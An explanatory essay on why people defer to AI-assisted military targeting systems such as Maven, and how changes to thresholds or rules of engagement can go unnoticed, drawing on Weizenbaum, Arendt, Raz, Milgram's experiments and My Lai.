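# Human compliance with automated military systems: why people defer to machine-driven war processes, and how policy changes can go unnoticed

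## Where people stand in a machine-driven war process

For decades, armed forces have used computers to help choose what to attack. In the newest systems, software searches sensor data for possible targets, labels and ranks them, and proposes a weapon for each. People then approve the results. A machine-driven war process is a chain of military steps, from gathering data to using force, in which software does much of the finding, ranking or deciding.

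Military officials usually answer worries about automated systems by pointing to the person who approves each target. That person may be judging the target or merely going along with the machine, and officials and citizens further away may not notice when the policy behind the process changes. The compliance argument holds that people will accept whatever the process produces because everyone followed the procedure. To test this argument, we first need to know where in the process people take part in decisions.

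### One target, from sensor to strike

The best documented example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), the US military's main software platform for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and the data company Palantir took its place. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains much of what outsiders know about how the platform works.

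Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, parked under trees near a village. It enters the process as drone video, satellite images, radar returns, and perhaps an intercepted call. US Central Command's version of Maven combined data from 179 sources on one map in 2024. People decide where to send the drones and which feeds to connect, but they cannot look at everything that comes back. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

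A computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise objects in pictures, processes the images first. When it detects a truck, it draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the identification. Trucks that the model missed have no box, and an analyst short of time has little reason to search for them.

Labeling an object correctly does not fully identify it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition since revised, distinguishes a target's physical features, which a sensor can detect, from its functional ones, which describe what it does for the enemy. Analysts can seldom observe function directly, and the doctrine says that working it out may take speculation. Software helps by showing an intercepted call alongside an image of a truck and a record of the truck's earlier movements. Large language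 models, the technology behind chatbots, can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. A person has to decide whether the truck really is a launcher, whose it is and whether it is in use.

The next step is ranking the targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which the software gives analysts a ranked list of targets to pick from. Each target comes with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. Under Air Force doctrine, a target matters only as far as it enables something the enemy does, so any ranking reflects a view about which enemy activities matter most. Somebody built that view into the software, or into its instructions, before the analyst saw the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure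 the decision space before the human enters it", and the ranked list is the clearest example.

Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the force's own orders about when it may shoot. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target prepares to leave, the only weapon within reach has a larger blast, and the software produces a new damage estimate. The officer, the commander and the lawyer have to weigh the target's escape against the extra risk to civilians in the village. The order of these steps varies. In the army exercises that Probasco (2024) studied in *Building the Tech Coalition*, soldiers narrowed the list to lawful targets before they ranked it by priority. The U.S. Air Force added requirements on civilian harm when it revised its targeting doctrine in May 2026 (*Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026).

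Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. It then sends the request for approval up the chain of command, where a commander can agree, refuse or ask for more. How long the commander has depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners found early enough to put in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers those they found too late, such as a launcher about to drive off. Speed also affects who approves. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that European forces change how they delegate authority if they want to target quickly, while keeping strong legal safeguards. Delegation usually means that someone more junior gives the approval.

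A user orders the strike from the same screen, a crew or battery fires, and the drone feed shows the result. Analysts then assess the damage. If the strike did not have the effect planners wanted, they may put the target back in the queue or choose another. Analysts can also discover at this stage that the truck was never a launcher, but only if somebody asks whether it was one.

CSIS maintains that this automation speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, since people still validate the labels. It gives no figures on how often they catch a wrong label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations independently.

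### Twenty people for two thousand

A comparison from Probasco's 2024 study is often used to illustrate what the software changes. The study looked at how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in an exercise series named Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than two thousand staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history.

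The figure is out of date, because Probasco's team did its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and Maven has improved a good deal since. It also compares a war with an exercise, Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The figure describes a hundredfold cut in staff, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time that targeting takes, which is a different claim.

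Much of the work done by the other two thousand was probably fetching and copying data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools people spent about 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent getting hold of it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Removing that work may be mostly a gain, but a person who copies a detection from one system to another also gets a look at it, and a smaller cell has fewer people who might notice something wrong.

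Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets soldiers choose and those they dismiss. Probasco does not link that goal to a cell of twenty people. If one such cell had to meet it, with everyone deciding separately and without pause, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice the number in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Officials credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran.

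### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a conclusion or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Ukraine has one called Delta, which gathers battlefield sensor data and lets commanders query it. Such systems date from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). The early ones used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

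An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, the simple example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Some weapons are harder to classify as autonomous or not. For example, a drone pilot may choose a tank to attack but leave the last stretch of the flight to software in case the radio link fails.

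Most of the military AI that the public record describes in any detail is decision support, at least in the United States. One reason is that forces had more video than their analysts could watch, and software that sorts video relieves that shortage without anyone giving up the authority to fire. Decision support also fits existing command arrangements, since Maven moves requests through the army's accepted approval steps, only faster. Certain types of autonomous weapons, by contrast, need a special senior review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not cover decision support. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through that review, either because nobody had proposed one that qualified or because officials had waived the requirement. Leading AI companies also consider fully autonomous weapons not ready yet,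 according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

The balance may be shifting. Jamming in Ukraine cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks gives this as one reason AI-enabled weapons have become necessary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some analysts doubt that the two categories can be kept separate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

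### The loop

People who write about these systems describe the human role by its place in a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, as the commander does with the strike on the launcher. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts unless someone stops it, such as a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles while the crew watches, ready to switch it off. When people are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. US policy does not forbid systems that work without a person in or on the loop. An army colonel working on defences against drones said in 2021 that it did, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the mistake.

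These terms describe single decisions better than whole processes. In the launcher's case, a commander is in the loop for the strike and an analyst is in the loop for every truck with a yellow box, but nobody is in the loop for the trucks the model passed over. An official can truthfully promise a human in the loop even when software alone determines most of what that human will consider.

### Rules of engagement and thresholds

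Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and against whom it may use force. They might let pilots attack missile launchers on sight but require a general's consent to attack a bridge.

A threshold is a number, set in advance, that determines when a system flags a target or how much expected civilian harm is allowed. Suppose a model scores every vehicle in a province on how much it resembles a launcher. If 300 vehicles score above 0.9 and 900 score above 0.8, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 triples the list of flagged vehicles. The analysts' screens look the same and their instructions have not changed, but the force is now considering attacks on 600 more vehicles, on weaker evidence.

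US doctrine once also set a threshold for expected civilian casualties, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". Strikes expected to exceed it needed approval from higher up. The Pentagon removed it in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*. Air Force doctrine still refers to national-level thresholds for civilian harm, and commanders must treat a target that exceeds them as "sensitive".

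A confidence threshold can serve in practice as a rule of engagement. Kahn and colleagues equate the confidence levels that commanders accepted from Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, with Israel's rules of engagement. Staff in any headquarters would probably argue over an order to attack people on weaker evidence, but they may not argue over a changed software setting that has the same effect.

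### What each group can see

Three groups would have to go along for the compliance argument to hold, and they see very different parts of the process.

Operators and analysts see individual targets in detail, with an image, a box around the object, a confidence level and a map. Maven adjusts the screen to each user's role and security clearance, so two people working on the same strike may see different information. An analyst can examine a launcher for as long as time allows and never learn what threshold put it on the list, or how many other vehicles the system flagged with it. Researchers studying automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, usually have this group in mind.

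Commanders and officials set the rules and thresholds, and they see totals. Individual targets reach them as requests with an estimate attached, after software and staff have done the sorting. Of the three groups, they are the best placed to judge the policy, but they are also the furthest from the raw evidence of how it is working, unless they ask for it.

Citizens see the least of the process. The Pentagon and its contractors have released more about Maven than they used to, including video demonstrations, and the Air Force publishes its targeting doctrine. But that doctrine refers readers to a joint manual that only holders of a military access card can open, and to a classified instruction on sensitive targets. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gave AI a larger role in designating targets. The change became public in June because Bloomberg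 had seen internal documents, as Amoussou (2026) recounts in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Evidence about results can take far longer to appear. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside analysis of early American uses of AI targeting in Somalia, came out nine years after Project Maven began. It found no sign that the technology had reduced harm to civilians.

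## The argument that people will go along

The compliance argument combines several ordinary claims about people with one claim about software. Written out, it has five premises.

1. People treat the fact that everyone followed the correct procedure as a reason to accept the result.
2. When a machine supplies part of the procedure, people check its output less than its reliability warrants.
3. The more often people use the machine, the less they check it.
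4. The rules that the machine applies can change while the steps that people see and carry out stay the same.
5. Citizens see less of the process than operators do, and they seldom object to it.

The conclusion is that war policy can change although the people whose acceptance it needs never judge the change.

Suppose somebody lowers the threshold for flagging launchers from 0.9 to 0.8. The analyst and the commander still do their parts correctly, so the result seems legitimate. After months of confirming boxes, the analyst no longer looks closely enough to notice that the evidence is weaker, and nobody outside the headquarters knows there is a change to ask about.

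Premise 4 is the one premise essential to the argument. If the rules could not change while the visible steps stayed the same, the force would still be carrying out a policy that somebody once judged, even if people approved every target without looking. If premise 1 is false, people will either object to results they dislike, even when the procedure was correct, or go along for some other reason, such as fear.

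Premise 2 matters less than it seems to. A careful analyst would reject many of the extra vehicles flagged at 0.8, and the jump in rejections would be a warning. But if the change is to the number of civilian deaths a strike may cause without a general's consent, an analyst who checks each strike against the rule in force will find that every one complies.

If premise 3 is false, an armed force could measure once how well its people check and then rely on the result. If premise 5 is false, citizens can force a correction, perhaps years late, and the conclusion holds only inside the armed forces.

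The conclusion is only that policy *can* change in this way, so one real case would prove it. But a defence ministry deciding how far to rely on human review needs to know how likely such a change is, and that depends on how strongly each premise holds.

### Where the premises come from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In the introduction to his book on computers, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he concluded that the public's decisions about a technology depend much more on what people attribute to it than on what it can do.

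Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding, a computation that a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgment. Weizenbaum thought computers should never make important decisions, however capable they became.

Weizenbaum's earlier paper, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), discussed the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games. Teams had built such programs over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the programs came into use, so nobody understood them completely. Policy makers handed their decisions to these systems while believing that they still made the decisions themselves, and responsibility, he wrote, had "altogether evaporated". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but he could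 not do this with the Pentagon's programs because they had no such author.

That is a strong version of premise 2, with some of premise 1. On premise 4, though, Weizenbaum held nearly the opposite view. He thought the rules in such a system became "immune to change", because anyone who altered a program that nobody understood would probably break it. In current software, by contrast, somebody can change a threshold in a moment. Even rules that stay the same can produce a new policy if the world around them changes. A rule written to find supply trucks on a jungle trail has a different effect on a road that farmers use.

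In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) explains why people would stop checking a system's output. If they cannot follow how the system reached it, they must either redo the work themselves or accept the output uncritically. At the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders hoped for, people could hardly redo the work.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was less worried. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, attributed the danger to poor managers, arguing that a competent one understands the basis of a program and stays willing to override it. But Buchanan had helped build Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum had singled out as resting on explicit theory. A chemist who doubted Dendral's answer could look up the chemistry, while an officer who doubts a target score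 may have nothing comparable to consult.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by Nobody, an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. She considered it a form of tyranny for that reason. Her idea does not depend on computers, but it helps explain how premise 1 can lead to the conclusion. If every official follows the procedure, each can answer for one step, but none can answer for the policy that the steps add up to.

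Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, scholars of international relations, have similar worries about the decision to start a war, in which a leader might ask an AI system whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller 2024) groups the likely problems under four "complications", which *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller 2026) develops. Erskine and Miller expect leaders to defer to machines out of automation bias, and to do so more readily if they mistake a fluent chatbot for an adviser that reasons. They also expect deskilling, the loss of expertise that people no longer use, which extends premise 3 to the longer term. Governments have promised to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, but Erskine and Miller think the human's role may shrink to "merely endorsing" what the computer produced.

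Erskine and Miller call their forecast speculative, and a further complication they raise could weaken it. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each build their own systems and give a president conflicting advice. That conflict might make the president stop and ask how the machines reached their answers.

None of these writers states the whole argument, and all of them give reasons to doubt premise 5. Erskine and Miller warn that a government unable to explain why it went to war may lose legitimacy with its own citizens. Weizenbaum expected people ruled by anonymous systems to feel impotent and fall into "mindless rage". Arendt thought rule by Nobody was among the main causes of the unrest of the 1960s. Support for premise 5 would have to come from surveys and the history of war.

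### Five reasons for the same click

Suppose five analysts each confirm that a truck is a launcher, and the system logs their confirmations identically even though their reasons differ. The first defers. She thinks the system is more likely to be right than she is, or that the procedure settles the matter, so she doesn't rely on her own judgment. The second consents, having looked at the evidence and the rule and agreed with both. The third is resigned. He thinks the truck belongs to a farmer, but also that objecting would achieve nothing. The fourth is afraid of what an objection would do to his career. The fifth is ignorant of the lowered threshold, so she cannot judge the change.

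Analysts who comply for different reasons respond to different changes. Learning that the software is often wrong would make the analyst who defers to it less willing to do so, but it would do little for the one who is afraid, who needs protection from his superiors. The analyst who didn't know the threshold had changed might object once told, or she might decide that the new number is reasonable and consent. The long dispute over Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments shows how hard it is to infer motives from compliance alone.

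In a 1964 essay on personal responsibility under dictatorship, Arendt argued that children obey, but an adult who "obeys" a government in fact supports it. She may be right about blame, but her argument is less useful for predicting what people will do, since the five analysts would react so differently to the same news.

The distinction also shows a gap in the compliance argument. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly about deference, while premises 4 and 5 are mostly about ignorance. A citizen who has never heard of a threshold has not accepted it, whether because officers followed the procedure or for any other reason. Closing the gap requires that citizens at least know a procedure exists and find that reassuring. An official's statement that a human approves every strike could have this effect. People would then defer to the assurance while remaining ignorant of the rules behind it.

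### A computed war and a railway timetable

The 1967 *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" is a clear fictional example of people complying with a machine-driven war process. Two planets have been at war for 500 years without using real weapons. Computers simulate the attacks and list the dead, and the people listed have 24 hours to report to a disintegration chamber, which they do.

Their reasons do not fit the argument so well. Mea 3, a young woman whom the computer has listed as dead, says that her life is as dear to her as anyone's. But if people refuse to report, the other planet will go back to real weapons, and their whole civilisation could die. She knows the rule and the reason for it, and she accepts both, with a good deal of fear behind her consent. Premise 2 does not apply here, because a treaty makes the casualty list correct by definition and leaves no errors to catch.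 No one has quietly changed the rules, either. The crew of the visiting starship, whom the computer also lists as dead, never agreed to the treaty and refuse to die. Captain Kirk complains that the tidy procedure has removed the horror that would have made people end the war, so the episode is better evidence for how a policy can last than for how it can change.

The German mobilisation of 1914 relied on railway timetables that the general staff had refined for years, not on a machine of this kind. The plan sent most of the army west against France, through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia. On 1 August the German ambassador in London suggested in a telegram that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because improvising a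 new deployment for a million men would produce an armed crowd with no supplies. The telegram turned out to rest on a misunderstanding, and late that night the Kaiser let the plan go ahead.

The staff had stopped updating its alternative plan, a large deployment to the east, in 1913. What looked like routine staff work had removed a choice about whom Germany could fight, which is close to premise 4. But the Kaiser gave an order that contradicted the timetable, and his expert told him that nobody could carry it out. For the few hours before the misunderstanding came to light, he is better described as resigned to the timetable than as deferring to it. The people who wrote the timetable were also alive and could argue about it. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had run the staff's railway section, published a book arguing that the trains could have gone east.

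People also deferred to paper timetables, so the compliance argument cannot rest on computers as such. Officers can also hide a policy change behind ordinary paperwork, as they did when they falsified reports of American bombing in Cambodia. Software makes the rules quicker to change and, in many systems, harder to read. It also produces far more results than two people could discuss in an evening.

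### When deferring is right

A person who accepts a machine's output without checking it may be acting sensibly. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that, roughly, an authority is legitimate for a person if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out alone. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons. Someone who reopens the question every time loses the benefit of having an authority. Raz was writing about people and institutions that issue directives, but his reasoning carries over fairly well to a machine that gives advice.

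An example with invented numbers shows the strength of this objection. Suppose the software classifies 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone classifies 85 correctly. The example counts all mistakes equally, although one that kills a family is worse than one that harms nobody. If she overrules the software whenever they disagree, the result falls to 85. If she overrules it only when something looks badly wrong, and so corrects three of its five errors but spoils one right answer, the result rises to 97. If she instead corrects one error and spoils three right answers, the result is 93, which is worse than approving everything. Light checking therefore does not prove automation bias.

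To answer the objection, the compliance argument must also claim that people's deference doesn't depend on whether it is justified. If an update or a move to a new country cut the software's accuracy from 95 to 70 percent, the analyst should start relying more on her own judgment. If she keeps approving at the same rate, she is no longer deferring for Raz's reason, even if she was before.

Anyone making this argument must also specify what the machine is reliable at. Software may be excellent at recognising launchers or estimating how many civilians a strike will kill, but that accuracy does not settle how many deaths are acceptable in order to destroy one launcher. Raz himself set aside matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Weizenbaum would surely have included killing among them. Others would say that the people being bombed have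 more interest in a correct decision than in who makes it, and accuracy figures cannot resolve this disagreement.

Raz also discussed the idea that people may disregard an authority's clear mistakes, and noted that a clear mistake need not be a big one. In his example, if exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without adding anything up. But a total that is off by thousands may look fine. An analyst can similarly see that a "launcher" is plainly a school bus. A lowered threshold is more like the total that is off by thousands, because it can affect hundreds of vehicles without making any one of them look absurd.

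### Whether war suits automation

All this assumes that armed forces can automate much of war, which Lindsay (2023) doubts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Lindsay separates prediction, which current AI does, from judgment, which means deciding what one wants. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Good predictions need plenty of representative data, and good judgment needs an organisation that can agree on its goals. Stable institutions, such as shared technical standards and the rule of law, help commercial firms get both. In war, enemies hide, change their methods and corrupt the data, while governments and their officers disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

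Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as favourable to machine learning. The conditions include large data sets, clear feedback and a task that does not change quickly, and war satisfies few of them. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before it had to work.

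Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to depend on people more, since people must repair the systems, adapt them and argue over what they should predict. If this is right, the compliance argument is weaker, because those people would often be well placed to notice a changed rule.

But Lindsay makes an exception for the most bureaucratic parts of military work, including intelligence analysis. Much of the targeting that the Maven system supports is also bureaucratic, with standard categories, a doctrine for each step and requests that go up a fixed chain. Lindsay also expected military AI to disappoint, as it had for fifty years. Since then, US forces have used Maven heavily in the war against Iran, so the disorder of war has at least not prevented its adoption.

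How reliable such software is in battle is a separate question, and Lindsay's case on it supports premise 2. If wartime data are poor and conditions keep shifting, people need to check the software more in a war than they would in a warehouse. Lindsay also observes that commanders expect their subordinates to explain and justify decisions, and treats this as an obstacle to automation. If an armed force dropped that expectation to suit its software, it would lose one of the few occasions on which somebody has to say what the rule is.

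## Why following procedure feels right, and when people refuse

Premise 1 of the compliance argument is that people treat a correctly followed procedure as a reason to accept the result. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested a simplified version of this premise. Each player started with 20 coins worth ten cents each, and one coin vanished every second. Players could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The instructions included a rule to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost the player $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and following it helped nobody. Among players who learned that another person had chosen the rule, 63.9 percent followed it.

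In other games of this kind, compliance rates have ranged from about 50 to 65 percent. Compliance depends heavily on what players think others do and would disapprove of. But a player who follows the rule gives up about a dollar, while following a targeting procedure can kill someone else, so people may be less willing to do it.

### Milgram's experiments

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men around New Haven for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale. Each man became the "teacher" in a rigged draw and watched the experimenter strap the "learner", a trained accomplice, into a chair in the next room. The teacher then tested the learner on word pairs and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage by one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. After 315 he fell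 silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

If a teacher was unwilling to continue, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Of the 40 men, 26 (65 percent) went to the end, whereas Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1 percent of people would. None of the men stopped before 300 volts, and many sweated, trembled and stuttered while they carried on.

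The 65 percent figure comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of those versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. The rate varied widely depending on how the experiment was set up.

| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another "teacher" gives the shocks while the participant reads out the words | 92.5% |
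| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 37.5% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 30% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level freely | 2.5% |

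An analyst who confirms a missile launcher on a screen is in much the same position as the participant who only read out the words. The people who may die are far away, and someone else will fire. But refusing should be easier for the analyst, because no experimenter stands behind the chair and another analyst in the room may well object first. That objection only helps if others can see it, however, and Maven shows different users different screens.

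Two of the pooled results fit poorly with premise 1. Milgram moved one version from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, and obedience did not fall by a statistically significant amount. In another version, a supposed fellow participant took over from the experimenter, and 11 of 20 people still continued to the final shock. If people obeyed because a respected institution stood behind the procedure, both changes should have reduced obedience more. Clear direction mattered a great deal, since only one man in 40 went to 450 volts when the men chose the shock level themselves.

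Milgram's evidence also has flaws that pooling can't fix. Nick Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set phrases. They also note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and someone who suspects that the shocks are fake has little reason to stop.

Later experimenters could not ethically repeat Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Burger found that 70 percent of people were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version. Of those who continued in Milgram's version, 79 percent went on to the end. If 79 percent of Burger's had done the same, about 55 percent of all his participants would have reached 450 volts. Burger also had some participants watch one other teacher refuse, and they obeyed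 about as often as the rest. One early objector may therefore reduce obedience much less than the two in Milgram's experiment did.

Newer replications match parts of the old pattern. In a study of 160 people in Poland, the psychologist Dariusz Dolinski found that participants obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. *Female leaders command equal obedience* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants in another replication obeyed a woman as readily as a man, which suggests that they were responding more to the role than to the person in it.

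### Handing over responsibility, or believing in the cause

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but no longer fully responsible for what the job does to the victim.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam) think that Milgram's participants carried on because they believed in the science and saw the experimenter as a partner in it. They call this engaged followership. Their best evidence, described in *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015), is how participants responded to the experimenter's four phrases. Only the fourth is plainly an order, and it nearly always failed. Participants answered that they did have a choice, and stopped. They had already resisted three times before hearing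 it, which might fully explain why it failed. But the order also worked worst in a milder study by Haslam and Reicher, in which participants had to attribute negative traits to social groups and each heard only one of the phrases.

In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram. They argue that a polite request from a professor can sound like a command, and that the fourth phrase contradicted the experimenter's promise at the start that anyone could withdraw. They also point to a problem in Haslam and Reicher's own data. Social psychologists who rated Milgram's best-known version expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most participants obeyed.

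Direct evidence for the agentic state is thin too. After the experiment, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering. Those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, although guilt may have changed their view by then. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, used a less direct measure. People acting on orders perceive a longer gap between their action and its result than people who choose freely, which psychologists take as a sign of feeling less in control. Grzyb and Dolinski had participants teach the learner before testing him, so that they would feel some responsibility for his mistakes. Refusals rose from 4 in 40 to 9 in 40, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

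Both explanations are probably true of some participants, and they lead to different expectations about machines. If Milgram was right, people will obey a machine once they accept that it is entitled to direct them, and they will feel less responsible for what follows. A machine cannot be held responsible, so they would presumably assign responsibility to the commander or the institution that installed it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, has observed that people tend to feel less responsible for mistakes when AI is involved. On Milgram's account, making each analyst answerable for each approval would lead to more refusals, although it would also put the blame on the analyst when something goes wrong.

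If Haslam and Reicher are right, the analyst's view of the war matters more than anything about the machine. An analyst who believes in the campaign will see the software as a colleague on the same side and act on its suggestions without pressure, while one who has come to doubt the war will start to reject them. Their account also suggests that people may follow a decision-support system more readily than one that issues orders, because it makes recommendations and gives a score or a reason, much like the experimenter's milder phrases.

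### After My Lai

In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Three years later a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley said he had been following orders. Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton then surveyed 989 Americans about the case. They asked respondents what they themselves would do if ordered to shoot everyone in a village suspected of helping the enemy, including old men, women and children. Fifty-one percent said they would follow the order, and 33 percent said they would refuse. Sixty-seven percent thought most people would shoot.

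People who hear Milgram's experiment described almost always say they would have stopped early, but here about half of the public said, under no pressure, that they would kill. Some of them were probably expressing sympathy for Calley, whom many Americans saw as a scapegoat for his superiors, so the figure predicts behaviour poorly. It is better evidence of what people thought a soldier *ought* to do, which is closer to premise 1 than anything in Milgram's experiment.

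In *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), Kelman and Hamilton described three processes that weaken people's usual resistance to killing. The first is authorisation, in which an order from a legitimate authority makes a person's own moral judgment seem irrelevant. The second is routinisation, in which an organisation breaks the act into small, regular tasks, so that nobody has occasion to ask whether to do it at all. The third is dehumanisation, in which people come to see the victims as outside the community to which moral rules apply.

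Of these, routinisation fits a machine-driven war process best. Checking a yellow box, estimating damage and matching a weapon to a target are all ordinary office tasks. Authorisation fits less well, because a ranked list is advice and the analyst is supposed to question it. It is harder to say whether software dehumanises people. Software turns them into coordinates and scores, but so did paper target folders, and a clear drone video may show more of a person than bomber crews saw.

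Even at My Lai some soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown out. Thompson had his own evidence, because he had seen the bodies from the air, and he belonged to a different unit, so he did not take orders from Calley.

### Fair procedures, and software that decides

Soldiers act under orders, but most people who would have to accept a machine-driven war process only hear about its results. Procedural legitimacy is a more useful idea for understanding their acceptance. It means accepting a decision because of how it was made, whatever its content.

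The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this line of research with *Procedural Justice* (1975). Students in their simulated legal disputes thought a hearing fairer when their own side, rather than the court's investigator, controlled the presentation of its case, even when they lost. Tom Tyler, another psychologist, later interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that belief in the authorities' legitimacy explained who obeyed better than fear of punishment did. People judged that legitimacy largely by whether officials had listened, been neutral and shown respect.

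Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer even when it doesn't change the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work goal only after the experimenter had set it. These students rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say did, though less fair than students who had spoken beforehand did.

Applying this research to war requires care because most of it concerns people who are party to the decision. A family living near a suspected launcher gets no hearing. A citizen reading about a strike there has no case to present and can only judge whether the process sounds careful and neutral.

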